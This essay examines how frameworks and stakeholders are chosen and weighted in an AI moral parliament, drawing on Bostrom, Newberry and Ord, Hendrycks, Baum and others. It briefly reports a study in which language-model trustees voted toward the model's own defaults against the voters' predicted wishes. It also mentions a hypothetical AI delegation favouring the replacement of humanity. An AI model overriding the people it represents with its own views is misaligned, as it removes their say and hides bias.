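# Choosing which ethical frameworks sit in an AI moral parliament

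## What is a moral parliament, and what does a seat in it do?

A moral parliament is a decision procedure in which delegates representing different ethical views bargain and vote on what to do. Philosophers at Oxford devised it for one person who does not know which ethical theory is correct, and AI researchers have since proposed it as a way to guide AI systems without tying them to one theory. A framework is any ethical theory or moral tradition that could have delegates in the parliament, such as utilitarianism or Confucian ethics, and a seat is one unit of voting power. Before the parliament can decide anything, someone has to choose which frameworks get seats and how many each gets. The Oxford philosophers left out this step for a good reason, but that reason no longer applies when the parliament guides an AI system that millions of people use.

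### Moral uncertainty and the standard theories

In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares someone deciding whether to take an umbrella without knowing if it will rain with someone deciding what to have for dinner without knowing if eating meat is permissible. The first person is unsure of a fact, and the standard answer is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible result of an action by its probability, adding these up, and taking the action with the highest total. The second person faces moral uncertainty. Someone could know everything about a pork pie's nutritional value, and about the pig and the farm it came from, and still not know whether eating the pie is wrong.

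Philosophers express this kind of doubt in credences, the probabilities a person assigns to different moral theories being correct. For example, someone might have 70% credence in one theory and 30% in another. Most discussions include three families of theory.

Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, hold that wellbeing is the only thing good in itself, that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. On this view, it is usually right to tell a lie that saves a life.

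Deontologists judge actions first by duties and prohibitions, not by outcomes alone. They hold that some actions, such as lying or killing, are wrong even when good would come of them. Immanuel Kant is the usual example, but many religious codes are also deontological. *Introduction to ML Safety*, a set of course slides by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, likens the reasoning to checking cases in a computer program: if a person lied, the person acted wrongly.

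Virtue ethicists begin with character. A virtue is a good trait, such as honesty or courage, and the right action is roughly what a person with such traits would do. This guidance is less definite than a rule to follow or a total to maximize, which has affected its use in engineering. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on aligning AI with human values, consequentialism has thrived in machine learning while concrete implementations of virtue ethics "remain in their infancy".

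### Bargaining under a lottery that never takes place

The moral parliament first appeared publicly in a short blog post, Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009). In his proposal, a person assigns a probability to each of a set of mutually exclusive moral theories. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

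Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51 of 100 seats could ignore the other 49. Bostrom's remedy was to have the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates never find out. Delegates therefore have a reason to bargain even with a bloc of ten seats, because they think it has a 10% chance of getting something they may strongly dislike.

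Bostrom's example is a person who gives 10% credence to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of wellbeing, and 90% to egoism, the view that one should serve only oneself. He thought this person would live mostly selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risk. The utilitarian delegates give up influence over matters they care little about in exchange for influence over existential risk, which they think is enormously important. He called the parliament "a kind of metaphor" that is not literally correct and is somewhat under-determined.

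*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a fuller account twelve years later. In its simplest version, a theory gets one delegate for each percentage point of credence, for 100 in total. Before a vote, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise. Each then casts a single vote. The delegates believe the winner will be chosen by proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes. As in the earlier proposal, the option with the most votes actually takes effect. Members of a real legislature would eventually notice the deception, but whoever imagines the delegates can simply stipulate that they don't know about it. That is hard to do when the delegates are language models, which may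 have been trained on the report.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord test the idea with an example in which a woman named Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare is a form of utilitarianism that counts only humans. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs, but gives negligible weight to clams. Animal Welfare counts all three. No Pork is a deontological ban on eating pork that doesn't cover the other two dishes.

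| View | Delegates | Meals Kira may eat if the view is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | only the pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | only the linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | only the curry |
| No Pork | 20 | the linguine or the curry |

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which one has the highest credence. Kira's highest credence is 40%, in Human Welfare, so she eats the pie even though she is 60% sure that doing so is wrong. The rule's answer also depends on how finely one divides the theories.

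Under My Favourite Option, she chooses the meal most likely to be permissible. The pie has a 40% chance of being permissible, the curry 30% (10 plus 20) and the linguine 50% (30 plus 20), so she has the linguine. Newberry and Ord object that this rule ignores how much is at stake. Choosing wrongly means only a worse dinner if Human Welfare is right, but it means complicity in needless slaughter or the breach of an absolute rule if one of the other views is right.

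A third rule, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, applies the umbrella method to morality. Kira gives each meal a score under each theory, weights the scores by her credences and adds them up. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win, but they supply no scores, so the ones here are invented. Under Human Welfare, the pie scores 0, the linguine −1 and the curry −2. Under Vertebrate Welfare, the linguine scores 0, the curry −1 and the pie −50. Under Animal Welfare, the curry scores 0 and the other two −50. Under No Pork, the pie scores −100 and the others 0. The totals are −40 for the pie, −5.4 for the linguine and −1.1 for the curry, which wins. If the linguine scored −5 instead of −50 under Animal Welfare, its total would rise to −0.9 and it would win. Philosophers have no accepted way of deciding which of those two scores is right on a scale that all four theories share, a difficulty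 they call the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. The method is also vulnerable to fanaticism, in which a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could determine most of Kira's decisions even if she thought it almost certainly false.

A theory's credence fixes its number of delegates, so stating its claims more forcefully gives it no extra power. Sixty of Kira's hundred delegates strongly oppose the pie. Only the ten from Animal Welfare object as strongly to the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry, though few would pick it first. Because the delegates expect a lottery, the sixty want to bargain down the pie's 40% chance, and the ten want to bargain down the linguine's. Newberry and Ord conclude that curry is the most plausible outcome, though they admit that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

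That admission deserves more weight than they give it. Suppose bargaining fails and each delegate votes for a meal that the delegate's own theory permits. No Pork's 20 delegates have no preference between linguine and curry. Linguine wins with 50 votes if they all choose it, but if they all choose curry, linguine and curry get 30 each and the pie wins with 40, against the convictions of 60 delegates. Curry can win only with votes from delegates who would prefer something else, and a debate about one meal leaves little to offer them in return. Human Welfare's 40 delegates rank curry last. The offer would have to involve other motions, such as a concession next week in exchange for votes for curry tonight. A seat therefore gives a delegate one vote in the final tally and the chance to trade that vote beforehand, and what the delegate can get for it depends on what else is on the agenda.

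The one published attempt to work this out mathematically, by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, sets voting aside and treats the theories purely as bargainers. In her slides on the model, Greaves uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool of game theory. The agent picks the action $x$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(x) - u_i(d)\big)^{a_i}$$

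where $u_i(x)$ is the value of $x$ according to theory $i$, $a_i$ is the agent's credence in that theory, and $d$ is what happens if the talks break down. For $d$ she takes a lottery that gives each action a probability equal to the agent's credence that it is the best one.

Greaves's examples support the suspicion about Kira. In one, a person has 90% credence that eating meat is fine and marginally better than abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. With only those two options, no deal improves on the lottery for both theories, so the model recommends eating meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong is under the minority theory. A second issue can make a compromise possible. In another example, a person has equal credence in utilitarianism and a common-sense morality, and faces two simultaneous choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to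 give to the local needy or to the reduction of existential risk. Each theory's favourite package scores +10 on that theory and −10 on the other. The model instead selects the package in which the person kills nobody and gives to existential risk, which scores +9 on both because each theory prevails on the issue that matters more under it. In the slides, Greaves concluded that the model looked "if anything slightly inferior" to maximising expected choiceworthiness. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a related model in which theories receive shares of a person's resources, instead of votes, in proportion to credence.

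Newberry and Ord acknowledge other problems with the parliament. Suppose three theories have equal credence and their rankings of A, B and C form a cycle. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so a person who takes these choices one at a time can end up cycling through the options endlessly. Combining every decision of a lifetime into one motion would remove the problem, but nobody could work through such a motion. They also concede that political theorists have never agreed on the best kind of parliament, so fully specifying the moral one may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

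### Where the seats come from

Human Welfare has forty delegates because Kira's credence in it is 40%, a figure assumed for the example. Bostrom also starts with a person who already has a list of theories and a probability for each. Newberry and Ord point out that the rival methods all take the options and credences as given, and that by doing the same they can "sidestep questions around how the Moral Parliament is established". They picture the parliament in mid-session, with its members already in place. They add in a footnote that this assumption is part of how philosophers define the problem of moral uncertainty.

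This is reasonable when one person is deliberating, because the parliament exists to turn Kira's own doubts into a decision. Every theory she gives some credence to gets seats in proportion to that credence. A friend may think it callous to put 40% on a view that gives pigs no weight, and may argue with her about it, but cannot say that the seats misrepresent her. Kira also acts on the result herself, and she can change the seats by changing her mind.

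An AI system that answers millions of people has no single person whose credences can set the seats. Suppose it has two users, one certain of Catholic moral teaching and the other certain of utilitarianism. Averaging their credences splits the parliament fifty-fifty, which represents serious doubt, though neither user has any. The average also depends on earlier decisions, such as counting each user once and perhaps not counting people who never use the system but live with its effects. The company that builds the system could instead fill the seats from its own credences. This works formally, since a company can be as unsure about ethics as a person can, and someone might defend it on the ground that the company is the one acting. But then its staff's moral opinions govern what other people get, and the company can no longer claim to have avoided imposing a view. Newberry and Ord's theory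 doesn't favor or rule out any of these arrangements, because it applies only after someone has chosen whose credences to use.

Researchers have nonetheless used methods for handling moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups in society. The numbers then represent disagreement between people instead of one person's doubt. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how circumstances change the credences people give to ethical theories, lists several earlier works that do this.

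### The proposal reaches AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has done the most to bring the moral parliament into the literature on AI. In one paragraph of an appendix to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose research on an "automated moral parliament", in which parts of an AI system submit their decisions to an internal chamber that draws on "the ethical beliefs of multiple stakeholders". They hope the chamber would overlook fewer moral considerations than a system built on one theory, would be harder to game because of its redundancy, and could restrain a rogue AI faster than people could. A member unsure of a judgement might ask a human for help.

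Later discussions tend to start from the numbers in Hendrycks's essay *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). If people think there is roughly a 40% chance that utilitarianism is correct, 30% for Kantianism and 30% for virtue ethics, the AI simulates a parliament with delegates in those proportions. Suppose the utilitarian delegates want to replace humanity, perhaps with digital beings that turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently. The Kantian delegates adamantly oppose this, but they care only that nobody kills us, not how well we live. The two delegations therefore agree that humans will stay and the AI will maximise human wellbeing. Hendrycks thinks people would be much better off under this deal than under either delegation alone.

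The deal is attractive partly because Hendrycks chose what each delegation wants. The virtue ethicists hold 30 of the 100 seats and do nothing in the story. If the talks failed and each delegation voted for its own plan under a plurality rule, the utilitarians would win with 40 votes against 30 for each of the other two plans. It is also unclear where the proportions come from. A paragraph before the illustration, Hendrycks describes real parliaments, where seats follow the number of people who hold each ideology. The illustration instead assigns seats according to how likely "we" think each theory is to be true. These two measures can produce very different seat counts, because a theory's popularity may not match how likely it is to be true.

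The longest treatment is in Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, where a murderer asks a man named Alex where his friend is. Alex has 60% credence in utilitarianism, 30% in deontology and 10% in contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those people would agree to for mutual benefit. Utilitarians and contractarians would have him lie, and deontologists would not. Under My Favourite Theory, he lies. Under expected choiceworthiness, where Hendrycks scores lying at +500, −1000 and +100 on the three theories, he also lies, by a margin of only 300 − 300 + 10 = 10. In the parliament, he lies with 70% probability if nobody changes their mind. But the deontologists could win over the ten contractarian delegates, lowering the figure to 60%, or a delegate could suggest that Alex say nothing untrue but leave out the crucial information. Hendrycks finds all of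 these reasonable and sees no easy way to choose between them.

The 70% shows that Hendrycks departs from the Oxford version by treating the lottery as real. If the parliament is divided 60 to 40, the AI follows the majority 60% of the time. Under Bostrom's trick, a small party that fails to strike a deal gets nothing. In a real lottery, each vote adds one percentage point to the probability of action, so a framework with five of the 100 seats and an appalling plan has a 5% chance of getting that plan carried out if it can't find a bargain it prefers. This makes mistakes in allocating seats more dangerous.

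The textbook proposes training AI systems as the delegates, so that the parliament can deliberate in real time and leave transcripts that people can read. It also suggests that seats might go to stakeholders, the people or groups a decision affects, instead of theories. For a decision about public transport, these could be residents, commuters and environmental groups. The book's online summary, *Moral Uncertainty*, refers to "important moral views or stakeholders" but gives no test for which ones are important. Dale and Saad also arrive at a parliamentary approach to AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, but they start from arguments about the evolutionary origins of moral belief.

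### "Subjective and politically charged"

Hendrycks does acknowledge the missing step of choosing the theories. In a paragraph on challenges, he writes that "selecting a representative set" of them "may be subjective and politically charged", and that the procedure for assigning weights could also be contentious.

An admission rule determines which views get any seats, and a weighting rule determines how many seats each admitted view gets. Kira's credences settle both, because each theory gets delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and a theory with no credence gets none. A designer has to make the two decisions separately, and either can change the dinner. If Animal Welfare is left out of Kira's parliament, nobody remaining objects to the clams in the linguine, which is permissible to 50 of the 90 delegates left and the second choice of the other 40. It then becomes the obvious compromise.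 If all four views are admitted but Human Welfare has 51 seats instead of 40, it can have its pie whenever bargaining breaks down. Excluding a view is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, but it also removes the chance to propose an option that nobody else had thought of, which even a single delegate could do.

The word "subjective" can mean two things here. It can mean that no list of frameworks is the correct one, because no moral theory is true or false. In that case, further study will not find a correct list, and a larger panel can produce agreement without making the choice more accurate. "Subjective" can also mean that the answer depends on the judgement of whoever is choosing. Two experienced doctors may read the same scan differently, though the patient either has the tumour or does not. The choice of frameworks could likewise have a right answer that people with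 different training disagree about, and better arguments or a larger panel might then reduce their disagreement.

A choice is politically charged when groups with opposed interests contest it. This is separate from whether the choice is subjective in either sense. The number of people living in a district is a matter of fact, but parties fight over the census because it affects how seats and money are allocated. Kira's credences are personal, but no party contests them. Even if someone proved that utilitarianism deserves 40 seats, those who lost out could still object. It is also possible for every group to accept a settlement based only on taste.

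Hendrycks's term "representative" is also ambiguous, since a set of frameworks might represent the theories most likely to be true or the people affected by the decisions.

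## Should seats go to moral theories or to groups of people?

Kira's parliament contains only theories. The AI proposals add people, usually with no explanation of what difference this makes. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, seat stakeholders but defend their parliament as protection against relying on a single moral theory. Seating stakeholders doesn't guarantee that protection, because if every stakeholder were a utilitarian, the parliament would represent all of them and still rely on one theory.

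### Seats for truth and seats for representation

Giving seats to moral theories hedges against moral error, so each theory's share should depend on how likely it is to be true. Giving seats to groups of people gives them a say in decisions that affect them, so a group's share should depend on its size, or on how much its members stand to gain or lose, even if their moral views are mistaken.

Philosophers have mostly studied these two aims separately, as Barrett and Schmidt (2024) point out in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*. Theorists of moral uncertainty consider every moral view to which a person gives some credence. Public reason liberals hold that a state may impose a law on people who disagree about morality only if the law is justifiable to all reasonable people. The two tests can let in different views. For example, a philosopher may find a theory plausible even though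 no living person holds it, and may be almost certain that a reasonable neighbour's moral beliefs are false.

Giving seats to moral theories can produce a very different parliament from giving them to groups of people, as an invented case shows. A region uses an AI system to set rules for its fish farms, and the system considers three moral views. People First counts only human interests and favours the cheapest methods. River Care gives priority to the river and favours fewer fish in each pen. Fish Welfare treats the suffering of fish as a serious wrong and favours stunning them before slaughter. In a poll, 2% of the public agree with Fish Welfare, but the designers, who have read the arguments about animal pain, give it 20% credence.

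| View | Seats by share of the public | Seats by the designers' credence |
|---|---|---|
| People First | 53 | 42 |
| River Care | 45 | 38 |
| Fish Welfare | 2 | 20 |

Suppose the River Care and Fish Welfare delegates agree on a joint rule that requires fewer fish in each pen and stunning for every fish. The People First delegates reject it and vote for the current methods. With the same arguments and the same bargain, the joint rule wins by 58 votes to 42 if seats follow credence, but loses by 47 to 53 if they follow the poll.

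The two readings also differ in which seat allocations count as mistaken. If a second poll found that 6% of the public agree with Fish Welfare, a parliament meant to represent the public should give it four more seats. A new argument about fish pain wouldn't change the seats in that parliament until it persuaded people. In a parliament meant to hedge against error, the argument could justify more seats immediately, and the poll would matter only as evidence about whether the view is true.

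Weighting people by their stakes would give another result, because families who draw water from the river have more to lose than city shoppers who might pay slightly more for trout. But someone would have to decide how foul water compares with lost wages at the farms, which is one of the moral questions the parliament was supposed to answer.

### Three decisions before the system runs

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines proposals to have AI systems follow the combined ethical views of society. Baum argues that society has no single combined view, because any combined view depends on three design decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them).

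Much of his discussion concerns driverless cars. A car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers gives standing only to them, although other people bear the pollution. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car.

Measurement is difficult even with one passenger. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If the car records her driving, it will speed, but if it gives her a questionnaire about how she ought to drive, it will save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and each arguably captures her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses relative to present ones. The measured discount rates ran from −6%, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing, and differences in method seem to explain much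 of that range.

His example of bad aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it. The most persistent users influenced it most, and they taught it obscenities. One vote per person might have prevented this, but it can leave minorities unprotected, which is why each American state has two senators whatever its population.

Baum argues that designers can't leave all this to the AI, because a collective choice process can reconsider its own membership, but its initial design determines how it will do so. For example, women first gained the vote in the United States when men voted to give it to them. In the invented region, a motion to give the fish their own seats would start with two likely supporters in one parliament and twenty in the other.

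The argument shows that designers have to start somewhere, but their first choice need not be permanent. All-male electorates eventually admitted women, who could campaign for the vote. Fish and people not yet born can't campaign for seats in a parliament that leaves them out, so an early mistake about their standing is much more likely to last.

Designers who give seats to theories face versions of the same decisions, such as whose credences to use and how the delegates will vote. Baum notes that a designer who simply programs an AI with utilitarianism must also decide whether future people count. He thinks such decisions can matter more than whether the AI follows society's views or a theory.

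Baum also discusses an argument that would narrow the difference between giving seats to theories and giving them to groups of people. If large groups tend to reach better moral answers than individuals, a view's popularity is evidence that it is true. He points out that "better" then needs a standard independent of the group. A designer who relies on this argument is still trying to find the true theory, with a poll as evidence.

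### Members who cannot choose a delegate

Baum defines standing as having one's ethical views included. This definition suits adults, but babies and trout have no ethical views to include. They may still have interests, and standing in a wider sense means having one's views or interests counted.

Children are the easiest case. About a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote, and older children can say what they think. Excluding children could change the result, because young people's opinions differ from their elders' on some subjects, such as gay rights. Baum thinks the effect of excluding them may be modest if parents have standing, since parents generally look after their children's interests.

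Future people have no such protection. Most people value the distant future less than the present, and Baum expects an AI that learns only from living people to do the same. But giving future people seats in proportion to their numbers would leave almost none for anyone else, because humanity could survive for billions of years.

Animals raise both problems. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum warns that if they learn only from humans, they could continue the cruelty of factory farming or make it worse. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better, though at the extreme they might conclude that the animals should go free. If the invented region's farms hold two million fish and every individual counts equally, the fish get 80 of the 100 seats. Concern for animals gets two seats if seats are assigned by popularity, 20 if by credence, and 80 if by headcount.

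AI systems add another difficulty because their owners can copy them, and if every copy had a vote, copies could outnumber humans. But Baum argues that if sophisticated AIs deserved standing, denying it only because they would win the vote would resemble apartheid South Africa's exclusion of its black majority. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Baum cites, would avoid this dilemma by never building machines that merit standing. Baum replies that this could mean giving up some of the most capable and useful systems.

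A parliament of theories deals with all these groups indirectly. Kira's pig has no seat, but 40 of her delegates represent views on which its welfare matters. Nobody has to count pigs or guess how a pig would vote. But the pig's protection depends entirely on Kira's credences.

If animals or future people have their own seats, a human or an AI must act as their proxy. Baum asks who should get that role and how to measure the proxy's view of what those they represent want. A fish farmer, a vet and an animal rights campaigner could each claim to speak for trout, and they would vote differently.

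### Should a delegate repeat or judge?

Even when constituents can speak, their representative might not simply repeat what they say. Political theory distinguishes a delegate, who votes as the constituents would, from a trustee, who uses independent judgement about what is best. This sense of "delegate" is narrower than the one used in a moral parliament. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

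Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tested how much this choice matters when the representatives are language models in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025). They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on behalf of each voter. The results cover ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Each issue appeared in two opposite wordings. They also asked each model how it would vote with no voter in mind, and called this its default.

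As a mouthpiece, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each outcome would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short term ($s$) and the long term ($l$). The researchers combined the scores as

$$U = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)l$$

and counted the trustee's vote for whichever outcome had the higher $U$. They also tried a version with scores for six five-year periods, in which later periods could count for less.

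One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote no on universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, Claude scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the short term and $1 - \alpha$ is the weight on the long term, the totals are $70 - 15\alpha$ for yes and $50 + 25\alpha$ for no. The trustee therefore votes yes, against Maria's predicted wishes, when the long term counts for more than the short term ($\alpha < 0.5$).

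Across the contested issues, trustees that gave heavy weight to the long term voted more like the model's default. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%. The change varied widely across voters.

| Imaginary voters | Mouthpiece agrees with default | Long-term trustee agrees with default |
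|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On issues where experts agree, trustees generally moved towards the experts' view. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off, because trustees make better-informed choices on settled questions but introduce the model's biases on contested ones.

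The evidence for the first half of that trade-off is weaker than it looks. The models' defaults matched expert opinion on every settled issue, apart from one answer by Claude about genetically modified food, so the experiment can't distinguish a trustee that moved towards the experts from one that merely drifted towards its default. GPT-4o mini's answers were also unstable. As a trustee, it cast every vote for allowing genetically modified food under one wording and 97% of its votes for banning it under the other.

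The second half also has a problem, because the mouthpiece predicts a vote, which may rest on principle, while the trustee scores only what would benefit the voter. A Republican on a low income may oppose a state pension out of conviction and still be better off with one. Some of the shift could come from this change of question instead of the model's politics. The voters are also imaginary, so nobody can check the predictions or ask the voters whether they would want a trustee. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the gap between mouthpiece and trustee on contested issues was wider in the larger models, which gives no reason to think it has closed.

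Delegates in a moral parliament can hardly just repeat their constituents' stated views, because they have to bargain. The poll in the invented region had no question about combining fewer fish per pen with stunning. A delegate who is offered that deal must either consult the constituents or judge whether they would accept it. An AI answering in seconds has no time to consult them, although a city council with a week to decide could.

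How much judgement a representative may use depends on who or what holds the seat. A theory has no autonomy to violate, so a utilitarian delegate can follow the theory to a conclusion that most utilitarians have never considered. Maria might reasonably resent being represented that way. Fish and future people can only have trustees. If one language model plays all those trustees, and they drift towards the model's default, seats that look independent may vote much the same way. Fulay and colleagues similarly worry about concentrating decisions in the companies that provide the models.

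### Panels that seat both

A designer may want both kinds of seat because each has its own purpose, and some experimental panels have mixed them. But seats for theories represent credence and seats for groups represent shares of the population. There is no natural way to convert between the two, so the designer has to invent one.

In the fish farm case, let theories hold a fraction $\lambda$ of the seats, divided by credence, and let the public hold the rest, divided by the poll. People First then has

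$$42\lambda + 53(1-\lambda) = 53 - 11\lambda$$

percent of the votes. It loses its majority when $\lambda$ exceeds 3/11, or about 27%. A panel with a fifth of its seats for theories keeps the current farming methods, and one with a third adopts the joint rule. Neither the poll nor the designers' credences can show which fraction is right.

A mixed panel can also count one concern twice. Suppose the designers divide 100 seats among theories by credence, and Fish Welfare gets 20 because they think there is a 20% chance that it is correct. They then add ten seats for the fish themselves. Adding those seats assumes that fish matter morally, which the designers were unsure of when they assigned the first 20. Concern for fish now has 30 of 110 seats, or 27%, although the designers have not become any more confident about fish.

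Groups that overlap can each add something to the panel. River Care delegates and the families who live by the river both object to pollution, but the families know when the water smells, and River Care would also protect stretches where nobody lives. One way to check whether both groups need seats is to ask what the panel would lose if either left. Without the separate fish delegates, it would lose ten votes and perhaps some knowledge of fish biology, which an expert witness without a vote could supply.

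Other designs avoid adding the two kinds of seat together. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2018) proposes an architecture for ethical decisions by autonomous systems in which each stakeholder has an "avatar" on a moral council. Different stakeholders may reason from different ethical theories, so the theories need no seats of their own. But a theory that no stakeholder holds is not represented, and the council gives no protection if every stakeholder is wrong.

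*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) has the stakeholders who must approve a system before its release, such as owners, regulators or the people it affects, choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed. The software then plans with those theories. This gives people a say without giving them seats alongside the theories, but it doesn't by itself make their influence equal, because an owner who can refuse to release the system has more influence than a resident who can only object.

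Barrett and Schmidt suggest a principled way to combine the two aims, although they write about coercive laws, not AI. They argue that someone who takes their own moral uncertainty seriously has good reason to favour laws that all reasonable people could accept, but that very high moral stakes can override that reason. An AI panel built on the same idea would normally follow the people it represents and let the theories overrule them only in grave cases. The designers would still have to define a grave case. For example, the slaughter of two million conscious fish is a grave case under Fish Welfare but a question of cost under People First.

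## What counts as one framework, and does splitting it win extra seats?

Three of Kira's four views are forms of utilitarianism, so another author could have listed her moral opinions as two theories instead of four. A third author, more interested in what utilitarians mean by welfare, could have listed a dozen. Deciding where one theory ends and the next begins is what philosophers call the problem of theory individuation. Under some seating rules the way theories are divided makes no practical difference, but under others it determines what Kira eats.

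### Ten versions of utilitarianism

The problem is best known as an objection to My Favourite Theory, the rule under which Kira eats the pie. In an example from Newberry and Ord, someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. This person finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each gets 9%. Egoism, at 10%, is now the favourite, so the rule can require the person to do something they are 90% sure is wrong.

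Splitting one theory into two can change the verdict of My Favourite Theory, even if no moral opinion changes. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in a utilitarian theory that permits the killing and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she may kill. She then learns that her utilitarian theory is really two slightly different theories, and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids the killing is now her favourite, so she may not kill, even though she still has 60% credence that killing is permissible.

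Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) and proposed a definition of when two theories count as one. Under their definition, two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If Sophie is certain that her two utilitarian theories will never conflict in any situation she faces, they count as one theory with 60%, and the flip disappears.

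But hardly anyone can be certain of such a thing. In MacAskill and Ord's second example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. She is 98% confident in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and gives utilitarianism the other 2%. But she doesn't know exactly how much more weight the worse off should get, and gives 1% credence to each of 98 possible answers. All 98 versions of prioritarianism favour the equal distribution here and differ only in a few rare cases. Tracy can't rule out ever meeting one of those cases, so by the definition they count as 98 separate theories. That makes utilitarianism her favourite theory, at 2%, so she must choose the unequal distribution.

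In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) rejects this counterexample, arguing that it depends on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is the rival rule My Favourite Option. That rule can lead a person through a series of choices, each acceptable when it comes up, that together leave them worse off. The second is that the 98 versions obviously belong together. If they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

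In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond to an earlier form of this defence by saying that their argument doesn't need a general principle against doing what is almost certainly wrong. They could hardly accept such a principle, because they favour maximising expected choiceworthiness, which can let a small chance of a grave wrong outweigh a large chance of a minor one.

The second half of Gustafsson's dilemma seems to me unconvincing for a parliament, whether or not it works for a single choice. The 98 versions belong together in Tracy's decision because they agree about it, but they would belong in separate groups in the rare cases where they disagree. A designer must choose the parliament's members before knowing what they will vote on, so a grouping that changes from one decision to the next doesn't help.

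Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory in the same article, for a different reason. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories and expects a new argument to shift their credences by five percentage points, without knowing which way. They will then choose between a safe act worth 4 on both theories and an act worth 5 on the newly favoured theory but 1 on the other. Before the argument arrives, planning to follow the favourite has an expected value of 3.2 on each theory, while planning to take the safe act has 4, so following the favourite is the worse plan whichever theory is true. My Favourite Option has the same problem, so switching to it would not help.

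### Delegates who vote as individuals

In parliamentary terms, My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power, so the delegates have to be sorted into parties. Newberry and Ord think their version avoids the need for sorting because "delegates can vote as 'individuals'". For example, 90 utilitarian delegates have 90 votes whether they sit as one group or as ten groups of nine.

The arithmetic is right if the total stays at 90 and the ten varieties agree about the choice, as Newberry and Ord stipulate. But if each variety prefers a different way of giving money away and each group of nine votes for its own plan, the egoists win a plurality with their ten votes. The utilitarians could avoid that by agreeing on one plan, and they have every reason to. A single utilitarian persona with 90 seats would vote as a bloc without having to negotiate. In an AI parliament, then, listing the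 varieties separately could affect the outcome even with the total number of seats held fixed.

The larger difficulty is that a designer may have no credences to divide. The obvious fallback is to give every named framework the same number of seats, but then splitting one framework into several named versions gives it more seats.

Kira's dinner shows how much this matters. Suppose each of her four views gets one seat and approves every meal it permits. This is My Favourite Option in parliamentary form, with no bargaining. The pie gets one approval, from Human Welfare. The linguine and the curry tie with two each, the linguine from Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork, and the curry from Animal Welfare and No Pork.

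Human Welfare can be split into three versions, depending on whether welfare consists in pleasure, in satisfied desires, or in a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. If all three versions permit only the pie, the parliament has six members, and the pie wins with three approvals against two for each rival. Yet Kira is no more inclined to eat pork than before, because the split only describes one of her views in more detail.

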